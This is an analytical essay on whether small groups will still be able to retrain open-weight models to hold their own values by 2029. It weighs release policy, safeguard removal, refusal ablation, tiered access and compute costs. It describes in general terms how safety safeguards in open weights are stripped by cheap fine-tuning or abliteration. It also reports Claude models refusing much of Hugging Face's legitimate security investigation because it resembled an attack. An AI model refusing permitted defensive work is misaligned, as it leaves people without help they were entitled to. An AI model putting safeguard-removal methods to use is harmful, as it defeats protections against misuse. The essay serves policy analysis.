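# Will people still be able to change the values of open-weight AI models as the models grow more capable?

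## How open-weight models are given other values

A large language model is a program that continues text, one fragment at a time. Models differ mostly in their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter as they like. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, described an open-weight model as a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

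Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with the full data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. People who change these models therefore don't know exactly what text the models were trained on. But they can keep the copies they download, because the developer can't withdraw them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. People will still be able to alter copies of today's models, so the doubt is about stronger models yet to come.

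### Where a model's values come from

A model's values here are the moral, political and conversational dispositions that show in its answers, such as which considerations it raises, which side it leans toward and what it declines to discuss. A developer builds them up in stages.

1. Pretraining. The developer trains the model to predict the next fragment across trillions of fragments of text. This yields a base model, which can continue a sermon or a party manifesto equally well and has no steady outlook of its own.
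2. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer trains the base model to imitate example answers, and it starts to behave as an assistant with a recognisable manner.
3. Preference training. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred one more likely.
4. Reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Developers use RL heavily to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

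All training after the first stage is called post-training. The later stages overlap in practice, since one common form of preference training fits a scoring model to the comparisons and then uses RL to raise the language model's scores.

Training stages differ in how firmly they fix what a model learns. Casper and colleagues review evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that later training does not easily remove it. Dispositions seem to be less firmly fixed. In some experiments, filtering a whole field of science out of the pretraining text made a model hard to retrain in that field, but filtering for toxicity or for compliance with harmful requests had no such lasting effect. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to change a model's values, but a religious or political tradition involves knowledge and a way of reasoning as well as dispositions,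 and those may be harder to change.

### A Catholic society that wants its own model

Suppose that a Catholic teaching society with a few hundred members and one engineer wants a chatbot that answers moral questions from within the Church's tradition. A political party's education wing or a libertarian institute would face much the same task. A common complaint about ordinary assistants is that they leave religion out. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) examined how often models bring religion into everyday ethical questions and found that, on average, they did so in about 8% of answers. Gloo (2025), a technology company that serves churches, graded models on 807 questions from a Christian standpoint and reported an average score of 61 out of 100, falling to 48 on questions of faith. Unless the prompt stressed a Christian context, most models wrote "higher power" for God and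 "mindfulness" for prayer. Gloo tunes Christian models itself, so it has an interest in the result. Its top scorer was an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, two points ahead of GPT-5.1, so on this measure the society would have done no worse by starting from open weights.

A group that wants a model to reflect the values of its tradition needs weights it is legally allowed to modify, data that express the tradition, computing power, someone with the skill to use them, and a place to publish the result.

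The nearest real counterpart is Longbeard, the company behind the chatbot Magisterium AI. Its founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, described the work in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What is Catholic AI?*. Data took much of the effort. Longbeard began with about 600 church documents and expected textbook questions, but users brought their own troubles. It expanded the library to more than 28,000 documents. Papal homilies and audiences made a large difference, because in them popes had already applied doctrine to ordinary lives. At the time of the interview, the chatbot ran on an open-weight model. According to a later profile, Forbes Hrvatska's *Ovaj startup razvija katoličku verziju ChatGPT-a*, it runs on Gemini and GPT models, so the company may have switched or may use several. Longbeard has more money and staff than the imagined society, which would probably have at least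 as much difficulty.

### Four ways to alter the values

The easiest way is prompting. A society writes standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to audit models for ideological bias, lists templates for such instructions, including "Prioritize the moral framework of a {belief} {desc} in your reasoning", where the blanks are for a religion and a description. The society can also put passages of scripture or doctrine in the prompt, as Magisterium AI does with documents it looks up. Prompting doesn't require access to the weights, only a model whose provider lets customers write the instructions. Its effect depends on the model. *FaithfulBench* (2026), a test of whether a model's counsel upholds the user's own faith, cites earlier work in which scripture in the prompt raised larger models' scores on a test of virtue but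 had no effect on smaller models.

The next method is further supervised fine-tuning, usually with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. For a weight matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of the 16.8 million that full fine-tuning would adjust. This method requires the weights, a set of good example answers and a processor with enough memory to hold the model.

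*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how such examples can be made. For each model, the study picked the five demographic profiles on which the model did worst. It paired prompts describing a person from each group with the most common survey answer from that group, then used LoRA to train the model on questions about politics, economics, social norms and family. The test question was about religiosity, which the training had left out, to check whether a model trained on a group's other views also moves towards its views on religion. The study could not include Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, because the software that served it did not expose the weights. For the Catholic society, the choice of target answers matters more than the training method, because surveys record what members of a group say, which often differs from what the Church teaches, for instance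 on contraception.

Preference training and RL go further than SFT because they can penalise bad answers as well as reward imitation of good ones. They need everything that SFT needs plus a way to judge answers, either ranked pairs or a scoring rule. RL also needs the computing power to generate many trial answers. A program can check results in mathematics, but somebody has to decide what a good answer is in moral theology, though a grader like Gloo's, which uses models as Christian judges, could presumably also serve as a scoring rule.

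On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a hobbyist, pleyva2004, offers *scholastic-llm SFT-v2*, a small open model fine-tuned towards the register and citation style of Catholic scholasticism, with a warning that it is a research experiment and not a theological authority. The next stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on ranked pairs without a separate scoring model, and pleyva2004 labels the outcome a negative result in *scholastic-llm DPO-v3*. The project shows only that one person can change a small model's style, but Sanders reports something similar from a company with far better resources. He grants that fine-tuning helps with personality, but says that for doctrine it "doesn't hold up over a long tail", meaning the many unusual questions that users ask. He worries about the one answer in a hundred that reflects some other value system in the model.

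Longbeard responded by training its own model, Ephrem, from scratch. The version Sanders described is small, with 3 billion parameters. He said it beat comparable models by 50 per cent on the company's own fidelity test but still struggled with reasoning and with languages other than English. Forbes Hrvatska reports that the launch is expected in 2027. One company's experience, measured on its own benchmark, is not enough to show whether fine-tuning fails for traditions in general, but it is consistent with the evidence from Casper and colleagues that dispositions are easier to change than knowledge.

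The remaining way to change a model's values requires no training. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each word, while the model runs. An activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction that represents a trait and α sets the strength. A permanent edit to the weights has a similar effect. The best-known edit is refusal ablation, or "abliteration", which suppresses the internal direction associated with refusing. Both methods require access to the model's internals and a set of contrasting examples from which to find the direction.

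### Three aims that people run together

Someone who says that a model needs "fixing" may want it to refuse fewer questions, to be free of built-in censorship and bias, or to be faithful to a particular doctrine. The company Longbeard wanted all three at different times. It dropped Google's early models because they refused to answer certain questions about church teaching. It avoided Chinese models because they might have censorship and bias built in, and a DeepSeek model that another firm had corrected did not work for it either. In the end, it wanted a model that was faithful to church doctrine.

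Removing a model's refusals makes it answer questions it would otherwise decline, but adds no opinions or knowledge. Asked about euthanasia, a model changed this way will presumably reply in the same secular vocabulary as before. Of the changes people try to make to a model's values, this one has the most public examples, with more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News. Those models are poor evidence that a group can give a model the values of its tradition, though people arguing about customization often treat them as good evidence.

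Removing a developer's political slant is harder to define because it assumes there is a neutral position to return to. In some cases the goal is clear enough, such as getting a model that evades questions about the Chinese Communist Party to answer them accurately. In others, the default is itself a moral choice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, but a Catholic or a Marxist would see that average as slanted too. Business Standard's *To make artificial intelligence morally good, tech cos turn to religion* sets his remark against the objection that traditions contradict one another.

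Giving a model a positive set of values is the most demanding change. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that researchers in Lausanne have built an open medical model with the Red Cross and tuned it to the organisation's humanitarian guidelines. Values are easier to work with when they are already written down as guidelines. The anthropologist Webb Keane, quoted in Business Standard, objects to the idea that religion is a rule book from which one can extract principles. His objection applies as much to training data a society produces itself as to anything a laboratory does.

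Success is also harder to check. *FaithfulBench*, which covers eight traditions, measures "steadfastness", or whether a model holds to what the user's tradition counts as binding when the user pushes back. A model has learned only the tradition's style if it cites Aquinas in its first reply and abandons him in its third.

### The growth of community fine-tuning

The practice spread quickly in 2023. In February, Meta gave researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of base models, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. In March, a group at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest of them on 52,000 example answers to make a passable assistant, Alpaca. Hobbyists copied the method, and "uncensored" versions appeared that spring. In July, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

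Hugging Face became the main library for the resulting models. It passed one million public models in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast*, and its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 in late October 2026. Alibaba's Qwen family had more than 113,000 derivatives, or models made by modifying another's weights, according to the company's spring report in March (Hugging Face, 2026). By the autumn report the figure was above 170,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Independent developers accounted for 17 per cent of downloads before 2022 and 39 per cent in 2025.

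We can learn little about values from these totals. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models. In one example, a Granite model from IBM had eighteen direct descendants, but only five were fine-tunes. The other thirteen were quantizations, copies that store the same weights in fewer bits so that they fit on smaller machines. About half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. Software agents now post models too, and in September 2026 they created roughly one in seven of the site's new repositories, which include datasets and applications as well as models. Nobody seems to have counted the derivatives made to change a moral or political outlook, and they may be a small fraction of the whole. The figures do show that the tools and the habit of sharing are widespread. Licences seem to restrain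 people little, since Laufer and colleagues found derivatives drifting towards more permissive terms, which sometimes departed from the parent model's.

### The question in exact form

Someone will still be able to change the values of at least one open-weight model, if only on copies already downloaded. To be useful, the question therefore needs to specify who will be able to do this, to which models, and by when.

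Whoever wants to change a model's values might be a hobbyist with one computer, a group like the Catholic society with an engineer and a modest budget, or an organisation that can train a model from scratch, as Longbeard is trying to do. The answer could well be different for each of them.

Open-weight models trail the best models of the day, by 6 to 12 months according to estimates cited by Casper and colleagues. Mozilla's more recent estimate is about four months, and Hugging Face's autumn report gives two to five. These are averages, and the gap varies widely. On a benchmark of scientific work, for example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63. The published estimates also leave out the gap between the best open-weight model and the best one that the society's engineer could retrain.

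By the end of 2029, who will be able to give a model the values of their own tradition, so that those values survive unusual questions and pressure from users and the model keeps its general ability? How many months will their model lag behind the best closed model?

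## The case that customization will remain open to anyone

In early 2023, most open chat models had been trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers, so they picked up its manner, its refusals and, according to the developer Eric Hartford, its liberal and progressive bias. Hartford made some of the first uncensored derivatives and explained why that year in *Uncensored Models*. "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model," he wrote, naming Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims. He also thought that novelists should be able to use models to write villains, and that people should decide what their own computers do. He proposed "composable alignment", in which each group adds its own alignment to a model that follows instructions but has none trained into it, and he headed the next section of the essay "Even Google knows this is inevitable".

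A reader commented that anyone who removes "biased" answers will probably add a bias of their own. That is a fair objection to calling the resulting model neutral, but it doesn't apply to a Catholic teaching society, which wants a model with a definite point of view.

### Who welcomes this future and who only predicts it

Hartford wanted and expected a world in which every group has its own model. So does Nous Research, an American company that fine-tunes open models and publishes the results. Its *Freedom at the frontier* says the company made Hermes 3 from Meta's Llama 3.1 in pursuit of AIs that "seamlessly align to individuals and their needs and wants". Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous calls such models "neutrally aligned". He told the podcast network TWiT that the user tunes and controls them, whereas other companies impose their own policies. Nous is confident in this future because it believes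 that secrets get out. Its *Open Source AI Ethics* says, "Information wants to be free. Empirically, it always finds a way out," and cites the leak of Miqu 70B, a model that the French developer Mistral had kept closed.

The largest public show of support came in July 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had just unveiled a very strong model, Kimi K3, and promised to publish its weights, and people in Washington were discussing a ban on Chinese models. Microsoft responded by organising an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 2 August, 235 companies had signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, somewhat later, OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Nous and Google also signed. The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.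 They still want governments to avoid "premature restrictions", because open weights sustain competition and let customers adapt models to their own needs. Those needs are mostly commercial, and the letter doesn't mention moral or religious outlook.

Some signatories may be lukewarm. Fortune (2026) asked, with some reason, whether the big companies' support was genuine. IDC's *In Defense of Open Models* (2026) refers to reports that OpenAI had asked the government to restrict open releases linked to unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs without permission). Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". Anthropic did not sign, though it said it had never advocated a ban.

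Even the most enthusiastic signatories wrote that a strong AI ecosystem is "not a foregone conclusion", which is why they were lobbying for one. The personal essay *Open Weight Durability* (2026) says more bluntly that open models "are not an inevitability", though its writer loves them and hopes to run a private assistant at home. In July 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called it an "inevitable truth" that an open model would soon reach a higher level of capability. But he expected that to strengthen support for banning such models, so he was not predicting that people would keep access to them.

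Stephen Casper of MIT, first author of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, also predicts that customization will remain open to anyone, but he is much less happy about it. His talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) describes them in its full title as "Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable". In it, he granted that they spread power and let outsiders do safety research, but warned that offenders prefer open image models for making sexual images of children because the models run offline, where nobody moderates them. Because Casper builds safeguards for a living and presumably wants them to hold, his doubts about them count for more than the confidence of Nous, which offers customizable models, or of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them.

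### Nobody can undo a release, and changes are cheap

The argument that most of these people have in mind, at least in part, runs as follows.

1. Weights that a developer has published stay available.
2. Competition keeps producing new open-weight models that are close to the best closed ones.
3. No safeguard built into a model's weights survives a determined modifier.
4. Changing a model's values costs little enough for a small group to afford.

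So a small group will be able to give its own values to a model that is nearly as good as the best. This conclusion depends on all four premises. Without new open-weight releases, for instance, people could still alter the models of 2026, but by the end of 2029 those will be at least three years old.

Almost nobody disputes that developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights. The policy report *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats this as a plain fact, and the companies behind the July letter agree. The premise holds only if enough people have copies that no court or company can reach them all. For the Catholic society to benefit, its engineer must also be able to find a copy, trust that nobody has tampered with it, and use it lawfully. The relevant evidence is therefore whether ordinary users could still get a model after a developer or website withdrew it, since a copy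 on somebody's hard drive would not be enough.

The claim about new releases is more open to dispute. One argument for it is that a single good developer willing to publish would be enough. *Open Weight Durability* observes that Meta promoted open weights while it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead. Some company will always be behind, and giving weights away is one way for it to win users. Publishing can also help a developer that lacks computing capacity, because other companies can then host the model. According to Scientific American, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions for this reason three days after unveiling Kimi K3.

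Competition between countries also encourages open releases. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that restricting American releases would push the world towards Chinese models without slowing China down. Most governments, universities and startups can't afford to build a frontier model, so they will adapt whichever open one is available. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that people will adopt the best models regardless of where they come from, unless trade barriers stop them. Observers have been predicting since January 2025 that Beijing would force its developers to close their models, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that "the open releases have kept coming."

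If companies publish because they are behind, however, they have less reason to publish once they catch up. *Open Weight Durability* expresses doubt that a Chinese laboratory would release a model that beat Claude or GPT. Competition is therefore a reason to expect a steady supply of open models somewhat behind the best, but it gives little reason to expect the best models to be open. A shared fear of misuse, or anything else that affected every developer at once, could also end the supply even if each developer still wanted users. Webster notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in the same speech, and that China has not decided how to balance them.

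For the premise to hold until 2029, there must always be at least one developer near the frontier that can afford to publish its weights, is allowed to, and gains by it. The best evidence of this would be government rules, company accounts that show whether open release pays, and dated records that compare open releases with the best closed models. Download totals only measure the popularity of models that are already out. Written release policies and changes of leadership also matter. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported that DeepSeek adopted such conditions in December 2026. Nvidia has a financial interest in open models because it would rather not depend on a few huge customers who might design their own chips. Even so, *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) called the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive,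 Jensen Huang, a major setback for American open models.

The claim that safeguards can be undone rests partly on what has happened so far and partly on principle. Casper and colleagues write, "With enough fine-tuning on enough data, safeguards for any model can be undone." Anyone who holds the weights can set every number in the model to anything, so a safeguard can only make changing the model more expensive. Raising that cost is useful only up to the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, because anyone who could pay that much would build their own instead. But for a strong model, that limit is far beyond what a teaching society can afford. A safeguard that raised the cost of changing the model from a hundred dollars to a million would shut the society out, even though the safeguard could still be undone in principle.

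Supporters can reasonably reply that the society doesn't have to beat the safeguard itself if one skilled modifier does so and shares the result. The premise then depends on whether the most capable person willing to publish has a large enough budget and somewhere to publish. Evidence about this comes from outsiders who attack a safeguard with realistic budgets and a range of methods, since developers' own tests have tended to overstate how well their defences work. They also need to test whether a safeguard aimed at weapons knowledge makes it any harder to change a model's values.

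Casper and colleagues estimate that undoing a safeguard may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even when the attack runs for thousands of training steps. People who want a model to hold their tradition's values must also write or collect good answers and check that the model keeps to them. The paper leaves open how much the difficulty of obtaining data would hold people back, and it concerns misuse, where the person modifying the model has a narrower goal than instilling a whole moral outlook. For the premise to be true, a modest set of examples must change a model's answers to questions the examples didn't cover, without making it noticeably worse at everything else. This must work on reasoning models as well as on the simpler assistants of 2023. The evidence would come from testing models before and after training and including the cost of the data.

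### The means will adapt

One can argue that anyone will still be able to customize open-weight models even if ordinary fine-tuning becomes harder. Few people seem to have set out this case as a single argument, though Nous Research works on several of its parts. The strongest version has three premises.

1. People will go on wanting models with values of their own, and some will pay or work to get them.
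2. Several methods could take the place of do-it-yourself fine-tuning, and no single obstacle blocks them all.
3. At least one of those methods will be good enough and cheap enough for a small group.

Demand for customization can come from businesses rather than churches or parties. According to Brookings, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face asked Claude models to help investigate, but they refused much of the work because it resembled an attack. The company then used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Businesses with such needs will pay to maintain the tools for altering models, and a religious society can then use the same tools. Brookings reports that open-weight companies already earn money partly by adapting models for individual customers.

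Demand could still shrink if closed assistants became so adaptable that a page of instructions satisfied most groups. Nous denies that this can work, saying that closed models prompted this way "will collapse, sooner or later", but its business is offering the alternative. It would help to know how many groups still use a retrained model after a year, and whether it does better than a well-prompted closed model on the questions that matter to them.

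Four substitutes come up most often. The first is an open recipe, a published account of how to turn a base model into an assistant. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nous Research made its data and trained a reasoning model, and the company also published the weights. The second is rented training, in which a company with the hardware and expertise trains a model on the customer's examples. IDC argues that open weights and open post-training tools would let many more organisations build AI. The third is steering, which needs no training. The fourth is joint training, in which people pool their computers over the internet to train a model. Nous runs a network for this called Psyche, and presents joint training as a counterweight to companies and governments that might abuse central control.

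The argument is stronger because only one of these four has to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 40 per cent chance of being good enough by 2029. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 per cent. If all four succeed or fail together, the probability remains 40 per cent.

The methods are probably only partly independent, because they share some weak points. Open recipes and steering both need weights that someone else has published, so if new releases stopped, they would work only on ageing models. Rented training could continue on a company's closed model, but the company would decide which values it was willing to train. Joint training avoids both problems but needs a great deal of computing power. To judge how independent the methods are, one could list what each requires and identify any single event, such as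 a new law or a policy change at one large company, that would stop several of them.

To test whether any of the four methods is good enough, researchers could use each one to give a model the same tradition's values, then compare how well the results handle unusual questions and pressure from users, how much the work cost, and how far each model lags behind the best closed one. For joint training, the size and quality of the largest model that volunteers have finished would be a fair guide. The history of leaks, which Nous relies on, is a poor guide because leaks show that people can copy an existing model, while volunteers training a new one must find the processors and pay for the electricity.

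## The case that customization will be confined to weaker models or to experts

Two developments could stop the Catholic society from retraining a model close to the best. Developers may stop publishing their strongest weights, by choice or because a government makes them. Or they may keep publishing, but the models may grow so large and complicated that only a well-funded team can retrain them. The people who make these arguments write mostly about weapons or about who controls the AI market, so if they are right, the society's loss will be a side effect.

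### The argument from permission

1. Open-weight models will soon be able to give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
2. No developer can safely publish the weights of such a model, because whoever downloads them can remove the safeguards and nobody can monitor the use.
3. Developers will therefore withhold those weights, or governments will forbid their release.
4. Every developer near the frontier will end up in this position.

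So groups will go on retraining models, but only older or smaller ones.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that people with the skill to release a plague seldom want to, because they tend to have long training, a steady career and a lot to lose. He fears that a strong model could walk a malicious person with no such training through the work step by step. Developers of closed models can at least look for such people. CBS News reports that Anthropic found users working with Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons, then banned and reported the accounts. A developer that publishes weights can't ban users this way, because people can run the model without an account.

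It is less clear how soon open models will be this dangerous. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim judged that DeepSeek V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be, but he still called it irresponsible to skip safety tests before release, if DeepSeek had done so. Open models have improved a lot since then. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* puts K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5 on a general score, which is a poor guide to what a model can do in virology.

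The most developed proposal for withholding weights comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a research group in Brussels. Its report *Beyond the Binary* recommends tiered release, in which a model's openness depends on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, and they would apply for access much as they now do for genetic data from UK Biobank. Other people might work with the model in a sandbox, without getting its weights. The report says models that fit none of these tiers "must not be released at all". It acknowledges that this could leave most of the world without access to the strongest models.

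Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel return to the idea in a shorter opinion piece, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, which suggests that some weights might one day go only to verified users with approved purposes in high-stakes fields. A society that teaches moral theology would have trouble qualifying. A sandbox would help the society only if the operator let users train the model and keep using the result.

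How far behind the society fell would depend on where regulators set the limit for open models. If they set it at a fixed level of ability, open models would stop there while closed ones kept improving, so the lag would grow by a month every month. The lag could stay roughly constant if the limit moved with the frontier, as it does under DeepSeek's policy, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). Governments could also make the restrictions very broad. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he doesn't want open AI models banned* mentions a Senate proposal that made people fear the American government would shut down open models it considered a risk to public safety or even to the economy.

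The fourth premise is the weakest. *Beyond the Binary* itself describes how Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as a potentially high risk for weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek openly published an update of its R1 model that scored higher on general benchmarks. That summer, OpenAI delayed its open model gpt-oss and, as a test, trained a copy to do malicious tasks. It released the model after concluding that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than others already available. Within weeks, Özcan and colleagues write, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. If developers compare the risks of their models only with those of models already published, one careless release makes the next easier to justify.

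According to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety tests for only 3.6 per cent, or about 31. Many of the rest were presumably too weak to matter. The article also reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to attack computer systems. If that approach works, it undermines the second premise, because a developer could leave out this dangerous skill, which the society has no use for, and still publish the weights.

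Even so, restraint could spread quickly after a disaster. Özcan and colleagues warn that "one misuse could end openness altogether".

### What Anthropic asks for

Because Anthropic refused to sign the July letter, some people accused it of wanting open models banned. Amodei replied on 27 July 2026 in a statement published by Anthropic. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says that banning American businesses from using them would not help against criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. But he thinks open weights can carry a higher risk than closed ones, and he disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years even in the best case.

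Amodei wants governments to keep powerful chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and the model's alignment. He thinks whether open models add to the risk should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

A test that treats open and closed models alike could still be harder for open ones to pass. If a closed model does badly, its developer can add filters and monitor its customers more closely. A developer that publishes weights loses both options, so regulators might reasonably let a company sell access to a model but not publish its weights. The statement doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails. Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree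 to it. He thinks this may be possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

His other two measures could reduce the supply of strong open weights without any rule about openness. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and he believes that distillation brings China's best models within a few months of America's and that chip controls would hold them back further. If he is right and governments follow his advice, the society will have weaker models to start from.

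Anthropic and the companies that signed the letter have a commercial interest in the outcome. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones, and that the White House adviser David Sacks sees a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies. Amodei says that protecting American AI companies has never been his goal. The Centre for Future Generations has no closed model to protect and goes further than Amodei's statement, so commercial interest can't fully explain this view.

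### The argument from cost

The society could also lose out if every developer went on publishing.

1. The strongest open models will have trillions of parameters and owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning.
2. Changing the values of such a model without damaging it will take many processors, specialised software and experienced engineers.
3. Small groups will be unable to afford these.
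4. The smaller models that they can afford to retrain will remain well behind.

So even without a ban, the scale of the best models will leave their customization to funded teams. A commentator at The State of AI made this point about Kimi K3, writing that "scale itself has become the enclosure".

Moonshot's models grew from 1 trillion parameters in July 2025 to 2.8 trillion a year later with K3. LoRA trains only small additions to a model, but it still has to keep the model's frozen weights in memory. At half a byte per parameter, K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill eighteen 80-gigabyte processors before counting the memory used for training. Full fine-tuning often needs about 16 bytes per parameter, which for K3 would require 560 such processors.

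These numbers rule out a home computer, but the society could rent processors. Renting 24 at three dollars an hour each would cost about $1,700 a day, which a few hundred members could raise. The society could therefore afford to change the model's values with a short LoRA run if the software works, the engineer makes few mistakes and such light training is enough.

If the change needs RL, it takes much more computation, because the model must generate a great many answers during training. A person who can run a strong model at home may therefore be far from able to train it this way. Willison (2026) notes that one enthusiast got Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, to run on an Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. It generated about 1.7 tokens a second. At that speed, an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than an hour and a half, and a thousand such answers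 would take 68 days.

Companies have shown that outsiders can retrain models of this size. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built Composer 2 by giving Kimi K2.5 further pretraining and what Moonshot called "high-compute RL training", on a platform rented from Fireworks AI. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, cites Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that one quarter of the computing went into the base model and three quarters into Cursor's own training. Even the smaller share would be far more than a teaching society could afford. But Cursor was trying to improve the model's programming, and changing a model's moral outlook may take much less computing.

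Software is an obstacle too. K3 has a new architecture, and LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) says that when open tools are adapted to it, "most of a serving stack's assumptions break somewhere". But the tools for running K3 and for training it with RL were ready on launch day, with help from Moonshot and Nvidia. Small groups benefit from such work, but they depend on specialists to repeat it for each new design. A developer who had helped build training software for an earlier Kimi model described the existing open tools for big models as "surprisingly pretty abysmal" in a Hacker News thread started by addiefoote8.

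High costs hinder people who want to add values more than people who want to remove refusals. One skilled team can strip the refusals from a model and share the result with everyone who wants it. But a model with Catholic values is of no use to a libertarian institute, so somebody has to pay for each tradition's version. A small sect or a minor party probably won't find a sponsor, though a large tradition may.

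### Why the two arguments need different remedies

Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong. A small model that was very good at virology might be too dangerous to publish, even if it were cheap to retrain. The society might be able to download a giant model with no dangerous skills for free but be unable to afford to retrain it.

If permission is the obstacle, more money wouldn't help the society, which would need credible tests that clear models for release, ways to build models without dangerous skills, or a verified-access scheme that admits groups other than laboratories. If cost is the obstacle, it needs better software, rented training or good small models, and a law protecting open release wouldn't help. The July letter asks governments not to restrict open weights, so it addresses only the argument from permission.

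Either obstacle is enough to shut the society out. If each had a 30 per cent chance of doing so by 2029 and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. But they are probably linked, because progress on cost can make permission harder to get. In the same Hacker News thread, Workshop Labs said that it had made training code for large models fifty times faster on relatively small sets of processors. It was holding the code back while it checked whether publishing it would make dangerous biological abilities more widely available, which it expected would not happen.

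### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree about whether any developer near the frontier will still be publishing new weights in 2029. Three days after K3 appeared, Alibaba announced a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and promised to release its weights, which suggests that competition was still driving releases in mid-2026.

People also disagree about the risk of depending on a few suppliers. Optimists say that one willing developer is enough, and there seem to be several. But in July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI systems, were all open-weight models from Chinese companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A single decision by the Chinese government could affect all five. Amodei has suggested that training may become so expensive that all AI systems derive from "a very small number of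 base models".

Optimists point out that people keep undoing models' safeguards. Sceptics can answer that instilling a tradition's values in a model shaped by heavy reinforcement learning is a different task. People who modify models also rarely know what those models were trained on, though Tech Policy Press' *Open washing is everywhere in AI* names the Allen Institute's OLMo among a handful of models released with data, code and weights under unrestrictive licences.

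People disagree about cost partly because they measure different things. Von Csefalvay writes in *Post-training* that "the barriers of entry have never been lower" for post-training, and his examples are free notebooks and experiments on consumer hardware. This can be true of small models even as the best open models become too expensive to retrain. To keep up with Moonshot's largest models, the society would have needed the cost of retraining each parameter to fall by almost two-thirds in the year to July 2026.

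People who modify a model also need a way to distribute it. Hashim recalls that the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 still circulates widely even though the original was withdrawn, which supports the optimists. But that model is a small file, and anyone who wants to share a full copy of a retrained K3 must find a host for more than a terabyte.

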